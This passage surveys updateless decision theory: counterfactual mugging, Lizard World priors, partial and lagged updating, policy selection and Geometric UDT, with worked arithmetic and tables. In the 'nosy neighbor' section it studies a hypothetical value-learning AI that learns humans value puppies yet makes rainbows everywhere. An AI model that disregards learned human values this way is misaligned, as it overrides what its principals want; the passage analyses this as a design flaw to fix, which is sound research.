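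Further evidence doesn't help either. Suppose that w is 0.01 and that the agent makes ten observations on Earth, each of which would have been half as likely in Lizard World. A Bayesian's probability for Lizard World falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. An agent that updated on these observations but not on Omega's coin would refuse only for a reward above about $502 million, and after ten more such observations only for one above $514 billion. The updateless agent's threshold remains $490,050. Its policy has a separate entry for exactly these observations, and in that sense it may be quite certain that it is on Earth, but it chose that entry using the original 0.01.

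An agent that updates on everything also refuses Omega, though for different reasons, so another case is better than the mugging for comparing the two agents. Suppose the lizards reward agents who would burn $100 if they found themselves on Earth. At w = 0.01, the updateless agent burns the money if the reward is above $9,900. An updateful agent that knows it is on Earth keeps its $100, since it would gain nothing by burning it.

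An updateless agent that expects to meet Omega more often has more to lose by refusing, but only the meetings its prior led it to expect count. Suppose the lizards pay $1 million once, to agents who would refuse every time, and w is again 0.01. The agent will refuse if it expected one or two meetings with fresh coins, and pay if it expected three. If it expected two and Omega then turns up a thousand times, it will refuse a thousand times. A learner could learn to pay from that long record, but this agent will not, because the number of meetings it actually has does not change the calculation it used to choose its policy.

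### How strange a prior has to be

An agent needs a broad prior in order to learn, because no evidence can make it believe in a possibility to which it assigned probability zero. It could therefore give the lizards much less than a 1 per cent chance, but it shouldn't rule them out. Demski's example of a broad prior is the Solomonoff distribution, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and favours those with shorter programs. Each additional bit of program length roughly halves a world's probability. If Lizard World takes 20 more bits to describe than Earth, it is about a million times less probable, and by the calculation above the lizards need to offer about $5 billion. A short program can easily specify a far larger reward, so favouring simple worlds gives little protection if rewards can be of any size.

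In the comments, Wei Dai asked why this should be a special problem for updateless agents. A Bayesian might start out believing that a God who otherwise never intervenes will probably reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat apples. Dai thought that a good prior would give such a God a low probability, and that a good prior would also solve the problem with the lizards. He saw this as part of the philosophical problem of what our priors should contain, and doubted that it had much to do with learning.

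Demski granted that gods are a problem for everyone, but argued that lizards are an additional problem for updateless agents, and one that is harder to get rid of. A hypothesis about heaven and hell assigns probabilities to observations, so an updateful agent can abandon it when the observations go against it. The agent's trainers can also correct its estimates of the value of different actions. Neither method reduces the prior weight of Lizard World, which is all that matters to the updateless agent.

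The God Dai describes leaves no traces before death, so the Bayesian's observations are equally probable whether or not this God exists, and updating does not weaken the belief. The comparison between the Bayesian and the updateless agent holds in this case, but it fails for the many strange hypotheses that conflict with experience. A Bayesian would discard these within days, while the updateless agent keeps giving weight to any of them that makes a reward depend on its actions here.

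Another commenter suggested that the strange worlds might cancel out. For every world that rewards an action there could be one that punishes it, in which case neither would affect the agent's policy. Suppose there are anti-lizards, with prior probability v, who give R to agents who would pay Omega on Earth. The agent now refuses if

(w − v)R > (1 − w − v) × 4,950.

With w = 0.01 and v = 0.009, the reward has to exceed about $4.86 million, ten times as much as before. The lizards lose all influence only if v is at least as large as w. If v is larger than w, a big enough reward from the anti-lizards will lead the agent to pay even a mugger who offers terrible odds. Demski accepted that he had overstated his claim that an updateless agent with a broad prior would probably not learn. He still didn't expect everything to cancel, and thought that in many situations such an agent's actions would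 depend more on imaginary alternatives than on what it knew about its surroundings.

A limit on how much the agent can value anything protects it more firmly. If no reward can be worth more to it than $1 million is now, lizards with a prior probability below about 0.49 per cent can't make it refuse a mugging worth $4,950. The limit helps further if the lizards reward behaviour in a great many worlds, since only a small part of the total reward then depends on what the agent does on Earth. But Demski pointed out that the lizards could make the whole reward depend on refusing every mugging in every world, so an agent that paid Omega once on Earth would lose all of it. Even without this condition, the lizards could still make the agent refuse smaller muggings, because a lower probability of lizards is enough to outweigh them.

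Another suggestion was that an agent with limited computing power should first consider worlds that are more probable and easier to analyse than the lizards' world, and that lizards with similar limits would have little reason to study Earth. A real agent may well avoid the problem this way, but it would do so by leaving part of its prior out of the calculation. The protection therefore comes from the agent's limits and would weaken as its computing power grew.

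### Hypotheses that care about other worlds

In Lizard World, the lizards make the agent's payoff depend on what it does on Earth. The same dependence can come from the agent's own values. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) shows this with an AI whose designers don't know exactly what humans value. They have narrowed it down to puppies or rainbows, with equal odds, and the AI can find out which within three seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the wrong one is worth 0.

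The AI can make the same thing whatever it finds out, or it can make one thing if humans value rainbows and the other if they value puppies. On these figures, the best policy is to find out what humans value and make that, which yields an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. As in the envelope example, the updateless AI behaves just as an updateful one would.

Now suppose that each hypothesis about human values is what *Geometric UDT* calls a "nosy neighbor", a term Demski credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. Under a nosy hypothesis, what happens in other possible worlds also matters. If humans value rainbows, then rainbows are good even in the world where humans would have valued puppies. Under the puppy hypothesis, puppies are likewise good in both worlds. Suppose both worlds count equally under each hypothesis. Always making rainbows is then worth 100 + 100 if the rainbow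 hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false, an average of 100.

| What the AI makes | Average if only the actual world matters | Average if both worlds matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Whatever humans value | 95 | 95 |
| The opposite of what humans value | 0 | 95 |

The updateless AI therefore makes rainbows everywhere. If humans value puppies, it still learns this within three seconds, but the knowledge doesn't change what it makes. It even rates making the opposite of what humans value as highly as making what they value, because either policy satisfies each hypothesis in one world.

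The result depends on how nosy the hypotheses are. If each gives the other world a fraction n of the importance of its own, always making rainbows is worth 50(1 + n) on average. This exceeds the 95 from making what humans value only when n is above 0.9, so the hypotheses must be almost impartial between worlds. The threshold is much lower when one outcome is worth much more than the other. If puppies were worth 10 instead of 90, making what humans value would average 55, and always making rainbows would be better for any n above 0.1. A nosy hypothesis therefore influences the AI most when it assigns much more value to its preferred outcome than its rivals assign to theirs.

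A nosy hypothesis can make sense even if the value of a world depends only on what is in it. Cousin_it doubted this because, in the envelope example, a nosy hypothesis would have to be something like "the left envelope contains $100, even in the world where the right one does". Demski's explanation is that a world can contain facts about other worlds. For example, somebody in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, including what the AI would have done there. Mathematics alone may be enough, since it includes a description of both worlds, or a good approximation. Anyone who cares what happens in the Game of Life (a simple mathematical system in which patterns of cells evolve by fixed rules) even when no computer is running it already has nosy values in this sense.

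Dai's original theory allowed such values. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent has preferences about how a whole list of possible programs should run. Dai notes that these preferences reduce to a probability and a utility for each program only if the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another.

One option is to give nosy hypotheses probability zero, but Demski is reluctant to do this because human values may well be nosy. A person who thinks cruelty is wrong usually thinks it would be wrong even if people had grown up to approve of it. Another commenter suggested giving the AI a narrower goal, so that it tries to match its actions to the values it finds, without caring whether other versions of itself do the same. This would make the average of 95 the best available again, but it assumes in advance that the values the AI is supposed to learn are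 not nosy.

Cousin_it denied that there was anything to fix, arguing that if each hypothesis really values both worlds equally, the AI has no reason to work out which world it is in and should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that the AI should make rainbows if the even odds are the best description of what people want. But if people have true values that they can't yet state, and the odds merely express their ignorance, he thought it would be better for the AI to serve those values, whatever they turn out to be. Cousin_it answered that this makes no difference as long as both hypotheses are nosy.

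By expected value, cousin_it is right, and Demski's preference gives up some expected value. Making what humans value yields 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. Always making rainbows yields 200 in the first case and 0 in the second. So learning is not better on every hypothesis, because people who truly value rainbows, in both worlds, do best when the AI ignores the evidence. Learning protects against an outcome in which humans value puppies, the AI knows it, and there are no puppies. Demski acknowledged that the dispute is about whether an agent should always maximise its explicit estimate of expected value. He proposes having the hypotheses bargain with one another so that the AI can't ignore any of them completely.

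### Calibration and the source of the prior

Whether the lizards are a good reason to refuse Omega depends on where their 1 per cent probability came from. Suppose a lottery really did decide whether the agent would live on Earth or among lizards, with one ticket in a hundred for Lizard World. Agents who refuse Omega then do better on average, if the reward is large enough, and an agent on Earth that loses by refusing just drew the less profitable ticket. Suppose instead that there are no lizards and never could have been, and that the 1 per cent reflects only how little the agent knew when it started. The agent then gives up money because of a mistake, but UDT's formula treats the two cases alike.

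Demski has since developed a way to separate them. He treats a decision problem as a test that can be run on any method of choosing. The method receives a set of beliefs and available actions and returns a choice, perhaps several times in one problem, and the result is a payoff. The problem is calibrated for that method if the beliefs it receives match what happens when it chooses.

Demski illustrates the idea with the Smoking Lesion problem, an old objection to evidential decision theory. In the usual version, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer, so more smokers than non-smokers get cancer. Causal decision theorists smoke. If they all do so, with or without the lesion, smoking is not evidence of the lesion among them, and the problem's statistics don't apply to them. The problem is therefore not calibrated for their theory, and Demski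 thinks one shouldn't judge a method by its performance on a problem that misdescribes how the method behaves.

The version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is different because any agent can face it, even one that will never find the large box full. Omega has to consider what the agent would do if it saw a full box, though that may never happen. Demski allows this as long as the agent's beliefs are right for someone who has seen a full box. He also considers a stricter standard, under which an agent that might exist only in Omega's imagination has to know that this is possible. An updateful agent with this knowledge can often find the better action on its own. Demski favours the looser standard because it seems to cover more problems, but he leaves open the possibility that the two are equally general.

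Under the looser standard, which judges methods by their average payoff, every calibrated problem has an optimal updateless policy. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, that policy is to pay. But the agent must supply the prior needed to calculate the policy, because the problem provides only the beliefs that fit the agent's current observation.

Two versions of counterfactual mugging show why this matters. In one the coin is fair, and in the other it lands heads only once in 200 tosses. When the coin lands tails and Omega asks for $100, the agent is certain of tails in both versions. Suppose it has no record of the coin's odds. With the fair coin, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. With the other coin it is worth

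0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50.

The agent should pay in one version and refuse in the other, although its beliefs at the moment of choice are the same. If its prior contains only the fair coin, it pays in both versions, and if its prior contains only the biased coin, it refuses in both. So no single prior gives the best result in every calibrated problem. Causal and evidential theorists choose by their present beliefs (and, for causal theorists, by what they know about causes), so they don't need a prior from before the toss. They refuse in both versions and forgo $4,950 on average when the coin is fair.

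The obvious remedy, which Demski mentions, is to let the agent keep its prior alongside its current beliefs. For a coin toss, recording the odds would be enough. For a mathematical question, it is harder to say what to record, because someone has to decide which mathematical truths the prior already includes. Keeping a record of a bad prior, such as the Lizard World agent's 1 per cent, also doesn't make it a good one.

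Some philosophers would reject calibration as a requirement. David Lewis wanted a theory of choice that could also advise slightly irrational agents, including those who are mistaken about themselves. Demski replies that a designer has no reason to build such mistakes into an agent. He doesn't think real agents will always have calibrated beliefs, though, and notes that Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee they ever will. He would give up the requirement only in exchange for some guarantee about what an agent can learn.

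For an updateless agent, such a guarantee is hard to provide. The agent can gather evidence about which prior would have described its situation correctly, and conclude that 1 per cent was always too high a probability for the lizards. But using the better prior to choose its policy would mean updating on that evidence.

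## Updating late or in part

Several proposals accept that an updateless agent has to do some updating, and let it update on part of its evidence or on all of it after a delay. LessWrong's page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the aim as allowing some changes in the agent's probabilities without fully updating. The proposals differ over which changes to allow.

### One toss, every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which never updating looks foolish to him. The coin lands tails, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega returns, explains that it is still using the same toss, and asks again. It will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week in which it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails.

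UDT pays every time. By the prior, paying in any given week is worth $4,950 on average, just as in the single mugging, and if the value of money is linear, the weekly values add up. Suppose a dollar next week is worth 0.999 dollars now. Paying every week is then worth 4,950/(1 − 0.999) dollars on average, or $4.95 million, and a policy that skips any week is worth less. But the coin landed tails, so the agent has known since the first week that it will never receive a prize, and after 100 weeks it has paid $10,000.

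For readers who would still pay, Demski replaces the coin with a binary digit of π, again using the same one every week. If the prior gives 0 and 1 even odds, UDT pays forever, even after the agent has worked out the digit.

Readers disagreed about whether this is a mistake. Wei Dai commented that UDT's handling of the repeated mugging seemed fine to him. Another commenter saw no difference between this case and a single mugging with a recurring payment, which is right about the arithmetic. A third would pay every week in the coin version but leaned toward never paying in the π version, because a universe with a different digit would conflict with other things we know. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition, and thought Lizard World made the point better. He also finds the mugging more compelling when the digit is very far out in π, because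 such a digit resembles one toss in a long series in a way the first few digits don't.

The π version also raises doubt about whether Omega can find out if the agent would have paid. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers an Omega that pays $2 if the digit is 1, provided that the agent would have paid $1 if it were 0. Suppose the agent can compute the digit. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying on 0 costs it nothing, and if the digit is 0, it can refuse to pay. Suppose also that Omega simulates the agent and shows it a false digit, but leaves the agent's own calculations alone. The simulated agent notices the error, concludes that it is in a simulation, and pays. The real agent therefore collects $2 whenever the digit is 1 and never loses a dollar.

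To prevent this, Omega would also have to falsify the agent's calculations. Whether the agent wins the prize then depends on which calculations Omega manages to find and change, so two agents that would act alike in reality may be treated differently because they compute the digit in different ways. The post treats this as an unfair problem and concludes that such cases have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

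### Two conditions on learning

Demski states two conditions that an agent might meet to be updateless and still learn. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ be that prior updated on everything the agent has observed up to time n.

- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent acts by UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) is a time no later than t and f grows without bound.
- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time Tₙ after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.

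Under Eventual Learning, the agent judges its policies by a prior that lags behind its evidence but eventually includes every observation. In the same-coin mugging, the agent therefore pays until its prior includes the toss.

Learning-UDT is stricter than Eventual Learning because the agent's later decisions must be best by the original prior and by every updated one. No agent can manage this in the same-coin mugging, where paying every week is best by P₀ and refusing is best by any prior updated on the toss. With a fresh coin each week, the tosses after time n are still open under every Pₙ, so an agent that knows Omega's rule does best by all of these priors if it always pays. Learning-UDT therefore restricts the problems an agent can face, or at least those to which its prior gives non-negligible probability, while any agent can meet Eventual Learning by choosing a suitable f.

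An agent that satisfies Learning-UDT also satisfies Eventual Learning, except possibly during an early period. To see this, let f(t) be the largest n up to t for which the times T₀, T₁, …, Tₙ have all passed. Then f grows without bound, though perhaps very slowly, and at time t the agent's decisions agree with P_f(t).

Conversely, Demski says that Eventual Learning and ordinary UDT together imply Learning-UDT, but this needs an extra assumption. A decision that is best under both P₀ and P_f(t) may not be best under some prior in between, because its effects in worlds the agent has ruled out can cancel under P₀ but not under a prior that rules out only some of those worlds.

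Neither condition specifies how fast the agent should learn. A fully updateful agent, which updates on everything immediately, trivially satisfies Eventual Learning with f(t) = t. Demski says in a footnote that it also satisfies Learning-UDT. This is true on a loose reading that only requires the agent to use each Pₙ at some time, since it uses Pₙ at time n. It is false under the definition above, which follows his clarification in the comments. With fresh coins, the agent refuses every time it sees tails, but refusing never becomes optimal under P₀.

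He has in mind a slower agent that learns to pay Omega when the coins are independent. He uses Eventual Learning mainly to show that UDT can fail to learn, and doesn't insist that a rational agent must satisfy it.

### Half a lifetime behind

For example, let f(t) be t/2 rounded down, so that in week t the agent judges policies by what it knew in week f(t). Suppose it works out Omega's rule by week 4, and in week 10 learns of a coin toss that landed tails and will govern every later meeting.

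In week 19 the agent uses its prior from week 9, which includes the rule but not the toss, so it pays. In week 20 it uses its prior from week 10, which includes the toss, so it stops paying. By then it has paid ten times, for a total of $1,000. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have foreseen those ten payments and given the agent $100,000. Under the week-9 prior, the expected value of this policy is $49,500.

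If Omega tosses a fresh coin every week, the agent never stops paying, because each week's toss is too recent to count that week, while the rule has counted since week 8. The lag thus puts the agent at the middle vantage point, where it knows the rule but not the result, and nobody has to label evidence as "rule" or "result". The lag also frees the agent from Lizard World, since evidence against the lizards eventually enters the prior.

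The method depends on the agent learning the rule well before the toss. In Nesov's original story, the agent learns the rule and the result of the toss from Omega in the same conversation, so its lagged prior never includes one without the other. If the conversation happens in week 10, the agent relies through week 19 on a prior that includes neither, and its answer depends on how likely it considered Omega and No-mega before meeting either. From week 20 on, the prior includes both, and the agent refuses to pay.

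A predictor can also base its offer on an old coin toss. If Omega asks for money in week 30 because of a toss that the agent saw in week 10, the agent has already updated on the toss and refuses, and an Omega that foresees this won't pay on heads. A slower f would help, but for any f the agent uses, a predictor can choose a toss old enough that the agent has already updated on it.

Updating late can also lose the agent money. Suppose the agent meets Omega every week, with a fresh coin each time. At first it wrongly suspects that someone in another world rewards it for each week in which it would refuse Omega, and the suspicion is strong enough to make it refuse. In week 10 it gets conclusive evidence that no such world was ever possible. Until it updates on this evidence, it loses $4,950 a week on average by refusing. The same delay is worth $4,950 a week when the evidence is a single toss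 that governs every meeting.

| f(t), rounded down | Week in which evidence from week 10 first counts | Gain from ignoring the old toss until then | Loss from keeping the false suspicion until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| t/2 | 20 | $49,500 | $49,500 |
| √t | 100 | $445,500 | $445,500 |
| log₂ t | 1,024 | $5,019,300 | $5,019,300 |

The two columns match because the lag depends only on the age of the evidence, so it delays useful corrections for as long as it delays learning the result of the toss. Choosing a good f requires some idea of which kind of evidence will matter more.

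### Sorting evidence by what the predictor changes

The age of information is a crude guide to whether the agent should ignore it. *Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a better guide, with an example in which Omega's coin is a bit. If the bit is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided that the agent would have paid $1 if the bit had been 0. Before deciding on a policy, the agent can look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0 and matches the main bit 75 per cent of the time.

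Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If the auxiliary bit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25, and if it is 0, the same policy is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25. So the agent should look at the auxiliary bit and adopt the policy of paying only if it is 1, which is worth $0.625 on average.

The calculation assumes that when Omega works out what the agent would do if the main bit were 0, it leaves the auxiliary bit as it really is. Suppose instead that Omega always imagines the auxiliary bit as 0 too. It then predicts that the agent will refuse, and never gives it a prize. The agent still pays when the auxiliary bit is 1 and the main bit is 0, so it loses $0.125 on average. It would do better to choose its policy before looking at the auxiliary bit, and the best policy is to pay only if that bit is 0. Omega then predicts that the agent will pay,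 so the agent gets $2 whenever the main bit is 1, or $1 on average. It pays $1 only when both bits are 0, or $0.375 on average, so the policy is worth $0.625.

The post generalises this with the standard argument that free information never lowers the value of a decision, because the agent can always ignore it. Applied to choosing a policy, this means the agent should first update on everything that stays the same in the predictor's hypothetical, then choose the best policy for whatever the predictor varies.

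This gives a reason to update on Omega's rule and not on its coin. When Omega asks what the agent would have done on tails, it imagines a different toss but keeps its own rule the same. The reason holds even if the agent learns the rule and the toss together, a case the lag can't handle. However, the agent has to know what the predictor holds fixed, which is itself part of the predictor's rule. An agent that is still unsure whether it faces Omega or No-mega can't treat the rule as fixed without ignoring what the other predictor would do.

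Martín Soto describes a range of procedures from full updating to UDT, which ignores all new information when judging policies. A partly updateless procedure ignores some of the information the agent might learn and updates on the rest. One procedure is more updateless than another if it ignores everything the other ignores and something else as well.

An agent can update on only Omega's rule, only the toss, both or neither, which gives four procedures. Suppose the agent at first considered Omega and No-mega equally likely, and now it faces Omega and the coin has landed tails.

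| Information the agent ignores | What it does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and toss | Refuses | No-mega's prize for refusing outweighs the value of paying Omega |
| Toss only | Pays | Paying Omega is worth $4,950 on average |
| Rule only | Refuses | By tails, paying Omega can no longer win a prize |
| Nothing | Refuses | Paying costs $100 and brings in nothing |

Ignoring more information does not always improve the result. The ordering is also only partial, since neither of the two middle procedures is more updateless than the other. With ten pieces of information there are 1,024 procedures, and in most pairs neither is more updateless than the other. Updating with a lag can produce only the procedures that ignore everything learned after some date, so if the rule and the toss are learned on the same day, it can't produce the one procedure that pays.

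A real agent can't list everything it might learn, so it would need a program that decides, as each piece of information arrives, whether to update on it. Such a program could be more flexible than a list, for example by ignoring a fact with some probability, or by updating on five facts only if at least three are true. But the agent has to study the program to find out what the program would ignore, and may learn something in the process that it would have been better off ignoring.

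Demski suggests another dividing line, between uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about which prior is right. In his example, people want to build an AI that uses UDT with their own prior, but they have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. The AI will be able to tell which is theirs. If it is updateless about this too, it may sacrifice what matters under the true prior for the sake of the other. Demski thinks it should update on which prior is correct and then reason updatelessly from it. He thinks people are in the same position, still working out which beliefs they endorse.

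### An early stage that chooses for a later one

Demski had proposed a similar division of labour seven years earlier, for agents that learn by calculating. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017), an agent has n steps of computing time. After a much smaller number of steps, f(n), it uses its beliefs at that point to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the beliefs the agent will have after all n steps and returns an action. The agent then completes the remaining steps, runs the program on its final beliefs and takes the action it returns.

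Suppose that Omega bases its decision on a digit that takes 10,000 steps to compute, and the agent has a million steps. If f(n) is the square root of n, the early stage gets 1,000 steps. It can't compute the digit, so it gives each outcome a probability of about one half and chooses a policy of paying. By the end the agent knows the digit and pays anyway. If f(n) is n/2, the early stage gets 500,000 steps, so it already knows the digit and chooses to refuse. In general, the agent pays as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute.

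The method also helps against a predictor that has less computing time than the agent. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem puts $1 million in the opaque box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent. If the early stage is short enough for the predictor to follow the agent's reasoning, the agent does best to one-box just over 95 per cent of the time. It then always gets the $1 million and also takes the extra $1,000 in nearly one round in twenty, for an average of about $1,000,050. In XOR blackmail, the agent can work out at the early stage that paying would only change when letters arrive, so it chooses to refuse.

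In another of Demski's examples, a creator switches on an agent only if the creator can tell from its code that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than never exist. An early stage of the agent that doesn't yet know whether it exists will choose to plant them, but one that can already infer its own existence, from what it senses or from axioms about itself, doesn't have that reason to plant them.

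The early stage knows things it would be better off not knowing if f grows too fast, and chooses badly if f grows too slowly. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) points out that logical induction, which Demski considers the best available theory of uncertainty about calculations, guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs after a short time. An early stage could avoid the problem by choosing the policy "think for longer, then choose a policy". With that option, deciding early should never hurt. But the early stage will use the option wisely only if it knows how poor its beliefs are, and nothing guarantees that it will know this.

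One commenter proposed a chain of stages, with an even earlier stage choosing how the early stage will choose. This adds protection against learning too much, but the first stage knows even less than the original early stage did, and someone still has to decide how long that first stage should run. Demski called his own method "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. He had the difficulty of choosing f in mind when he discussed commitment schemes under Finnveden's post.

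Demski also describes a problem that he thinks no choice of f will solve. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, but not if it crosses for any other reason. According to a proof sketch that he had not checked in detail, an agent that selects policies in this way eventually proves that crossing is a bad idea and refuses to cross, however slowly f grows. A commenter doubted the argument and suggested testing it on an agent whose initial beliefs strongly favour crossing.

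By 2019 Demski was considering an agent that learns to be updateless, rather than one that starts from a fixed prior and tries to protect it. Its designers would specify what a good learner should achieve in problems like counterfactual mugging, and look for a learning method that achieves it. He left open what those requirements would be.

### Bargaining between possible worlds

Another approach changes how much weight each possible world gets, whereas the proposals so far concern when evidence should count. Demski credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant and to Kosoy's collaborator Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor. The idea is to treat the possible worlds as parties to a negotiation and look for a policy they could all accept. The Nash bargaining solution, mentioned earlier as a standard of fairness, picks the policy with the largest product of the parties' gains.

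In Demski's example, an agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times based on a single coin toss. The two parties are the agent in the world where the coin landed heads and the agent in the world where it landed tails. If they fail to agree, each ends up with nothing, so each one's gain is all the money it has at the end.

| Number of payments | Money in the heads world | Money in the tails world | Product |
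|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is largest at two payments, so the agent pays twice and then refuses. UDT with the original prior would pay all five times, for an average of $25,250. Bargaining limits the payments because each one takes a larger share of the money left in the tails world. If Omega kept asking forever, an agent with more money would pay more often, but under this rule it would always stop after paying about half its starting money. This fits the intuition that the first few payments are reasonable and the hundredth is not.

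The agent stops for a different reason than an agent with a lag does. It could have settled on two payments before the toss, and neither learning the result nor the time since the toss changes its decision.

The result depends on the assumption that each world gets nothing if there is no agreement, so the tails world stands to lose $500 by refusing. If each world kept its $500 without an agreement, any payment would leave the tails world worse off than refusing to negotiate, and it would never agree. Demski recognises that the world that benefits from the mugging has nothing to offer the world that pays. He asks the reader to imagine the payments as part of some larger bargain, and he calls the analysis hand-wavy.

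### Geometric UDT

*Geometric UDT* turns bargaining into a definite rule. One divides the prior into hypotheses and works out what an updateful agent would do. Call that policy π₀. If Vᵢ(π) is the expected utility of a policy π when hypothesis i is true, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

[V₁(π) − V₁(π₀)] × [V₂(π) − V₂(π₀)] × …

Each factor is a policy's gain or loss under one hypothesis, compared with updating on everything. A commenter pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number, so one also has to exclude policies that do worse than full updating under even one hypothesis.

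In the example of puppies and rainbows, UDT made rainbows everywhere because both hypotheses cared equally about both worlds. Geometric UDT can't do this, because the puppy hypothesis would get 0 when full updating guarantees it 90. With those payoffs the two hypotheses also have nothing to trade. Anything that gives one of them more gives the other less, so making what humans value is already as good as any permitted policy. (Making the opposite is still a tie, as it was for UDT, unless each hypothesis cares at least slightly more about its own world.)

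A change in the payoffs makes a trade possible. Suppose the AI can make either rainbows worth 100 or puppies worth 60 in the rainbow world, and either rainbows worth 200 or puppies worth 30 in the puppy world. Both worlds still have equal weight under each hypothesis.

| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what humans value (full updating) | 100 | 30 | 65 |
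| Always make rainbows (UDT) | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Puppies in the rainbow world, rainbows in the puppy world (Geometric UDT) | 200 | 60 | 130 |

Geometric UDT makes each thing where it is easier to make, and it does twice as well under both hypotheses as full updating does. Its average is 20 lower than UDT's because it does not abandon the puppy hypothesis.

An ordinary updateless agent would choose the same policy if it gave the rainbow hypothesis a prior probability between about 13 and 37.5 per cent. More generally, Demski points out that Geometric UDT can be described as UDT with a different prior, because it never passes up a chance to benefit one hypothesis without harming the others. He calls this the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior, which represents what the agent believes.

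His rule handles counterfactual mugging less well. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under heads and loses $100 under tails, so the agent refuses, even the first time. It will pay if it can trade, for example when a second Omega uses the same toss but asks for $100 on heads and gives the prize on tails. Paying both then gains a net $9,900 under each hypothesis. But if a single hypothesis, that the coin is fair, covers both results, paying gains $4,950 on average. The agent then pays, and in the same-coin mugging it pays every week forever.

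So whether the agent pays depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. *Geometric UDT* suggests giving more probable hypotheses more weight in the product, so that the division matters less. That can't help here, because no positive weight turns a loss for the tails hypothesis into a gain. Someone still has to decide which uncertainties belong inside a hypothesis, where the agent is updateless about them, and which belong between hypotheses, and this is much like choosing what to ignore.

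Demski describes another flaw, which arises when one hypothesis values exactly the opposite of another. A gain for either is a loss for the other, so the only permitted policies leave both as they were. Two of the factors are then zero, which makes the whole product zero, and the rule is indifferent between full updating and a policy that would help all the other hypotheses. One such pair is enough, and machine learning tends to produce very broad sets of hypotheses in which every one has an opposite. No policy can then improve on full updating for all of them. Demski suggests that the policy might have to satisfy only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes what humans value.

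### Limits on dependence between worlds

One could also leave UDT as it is and assume that distant worlds have only limited influence over the agent. Demski compares this to assuming that an environment contains no traps. An obvious objection is that the limit might not hold in reality, in which case the agent's prior would be wrong. Demski concedes that nothing rules out an Omega that keeps using one coin. But he suspects that an agent with finite computing power may satisfy such a limit automatically, since at any time it can believe in only finitely many specific connections between its choices and other worlds.

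Appel's *UDT1.01*, a series of posts that adapts updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power, makes the idea of a limit precise. Take an agent that chooses between two actions in each of N situations, and let xᵢ be the probability that it takes the first action in situation i. Suppose the chance of some event elsewhere, such as a reward in another world, has the form

c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N.

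The size of aᵢ is then the influence of situation i on the event. If aᵢ is 0.03, switching actions there changes the chance of the reward by three percentage points, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Since the chance must stay between 0 and 1 for every policy, the sizes of the aᵢ can't add up to more than 1. The event can therefore depend heavily on only a few situations, though it may depend slightly on many.

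This limit doesn't hold in a world that rewards the agent only if it refuses Omega on all of 1,000 occasions. The chance of the reward is then the product of 1,000 probabilities, so it doesn't have the form above. If the agent plans to refuse every time, failing to refuse even once would lose it the whole reward. Each of the 1,000 situations therefore has an influence of 1, and the other world has its full effect on the agent's decision every time it meets Omega.

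To find out whether early plans will dominate the agent's later choices, Appel compares the influence of its present action on some earlier or distant situation with the prior probability of reaching the present situation. If the probability is much larger, the agent's choice will mostly serve the situation it is in. A natural requirement is that, for any one distant situation, the average ratio of influence to probability tends to zero as the agent's history gets longer. The agent may then still defer to that situation occasionally, but the fraction of decisions in which it does so tends to zero.

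This requirement limits the influence of each distant situation separately, so the same-coin mugging satisfies it. Each week's prize in the heads world depends only on what the agent does that same week in the tails world, so no single prize influences more than one decision. But there is a new prize every week, and an updateless agent keeps paying for each of them.

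## Predictors the agent had never thought of

The proposals so far change how an agent uses probabilities it already has. But an agent may meet a predictor whose rule it never imagined, and then it has no probability for that rule.

An agent that has never thought of No-mega assigns it no probability, not even zero. This differs from being uncertain about the rule, because an agent that is unsure whether it faces Omega or No-mega has a probability for each and can choose a policy with both in mind. It also differs from having considered No-mega and ruled it out, which means giving it probability zero. Awareness growth happens when an agent first thinks of a possibility it had been missing.

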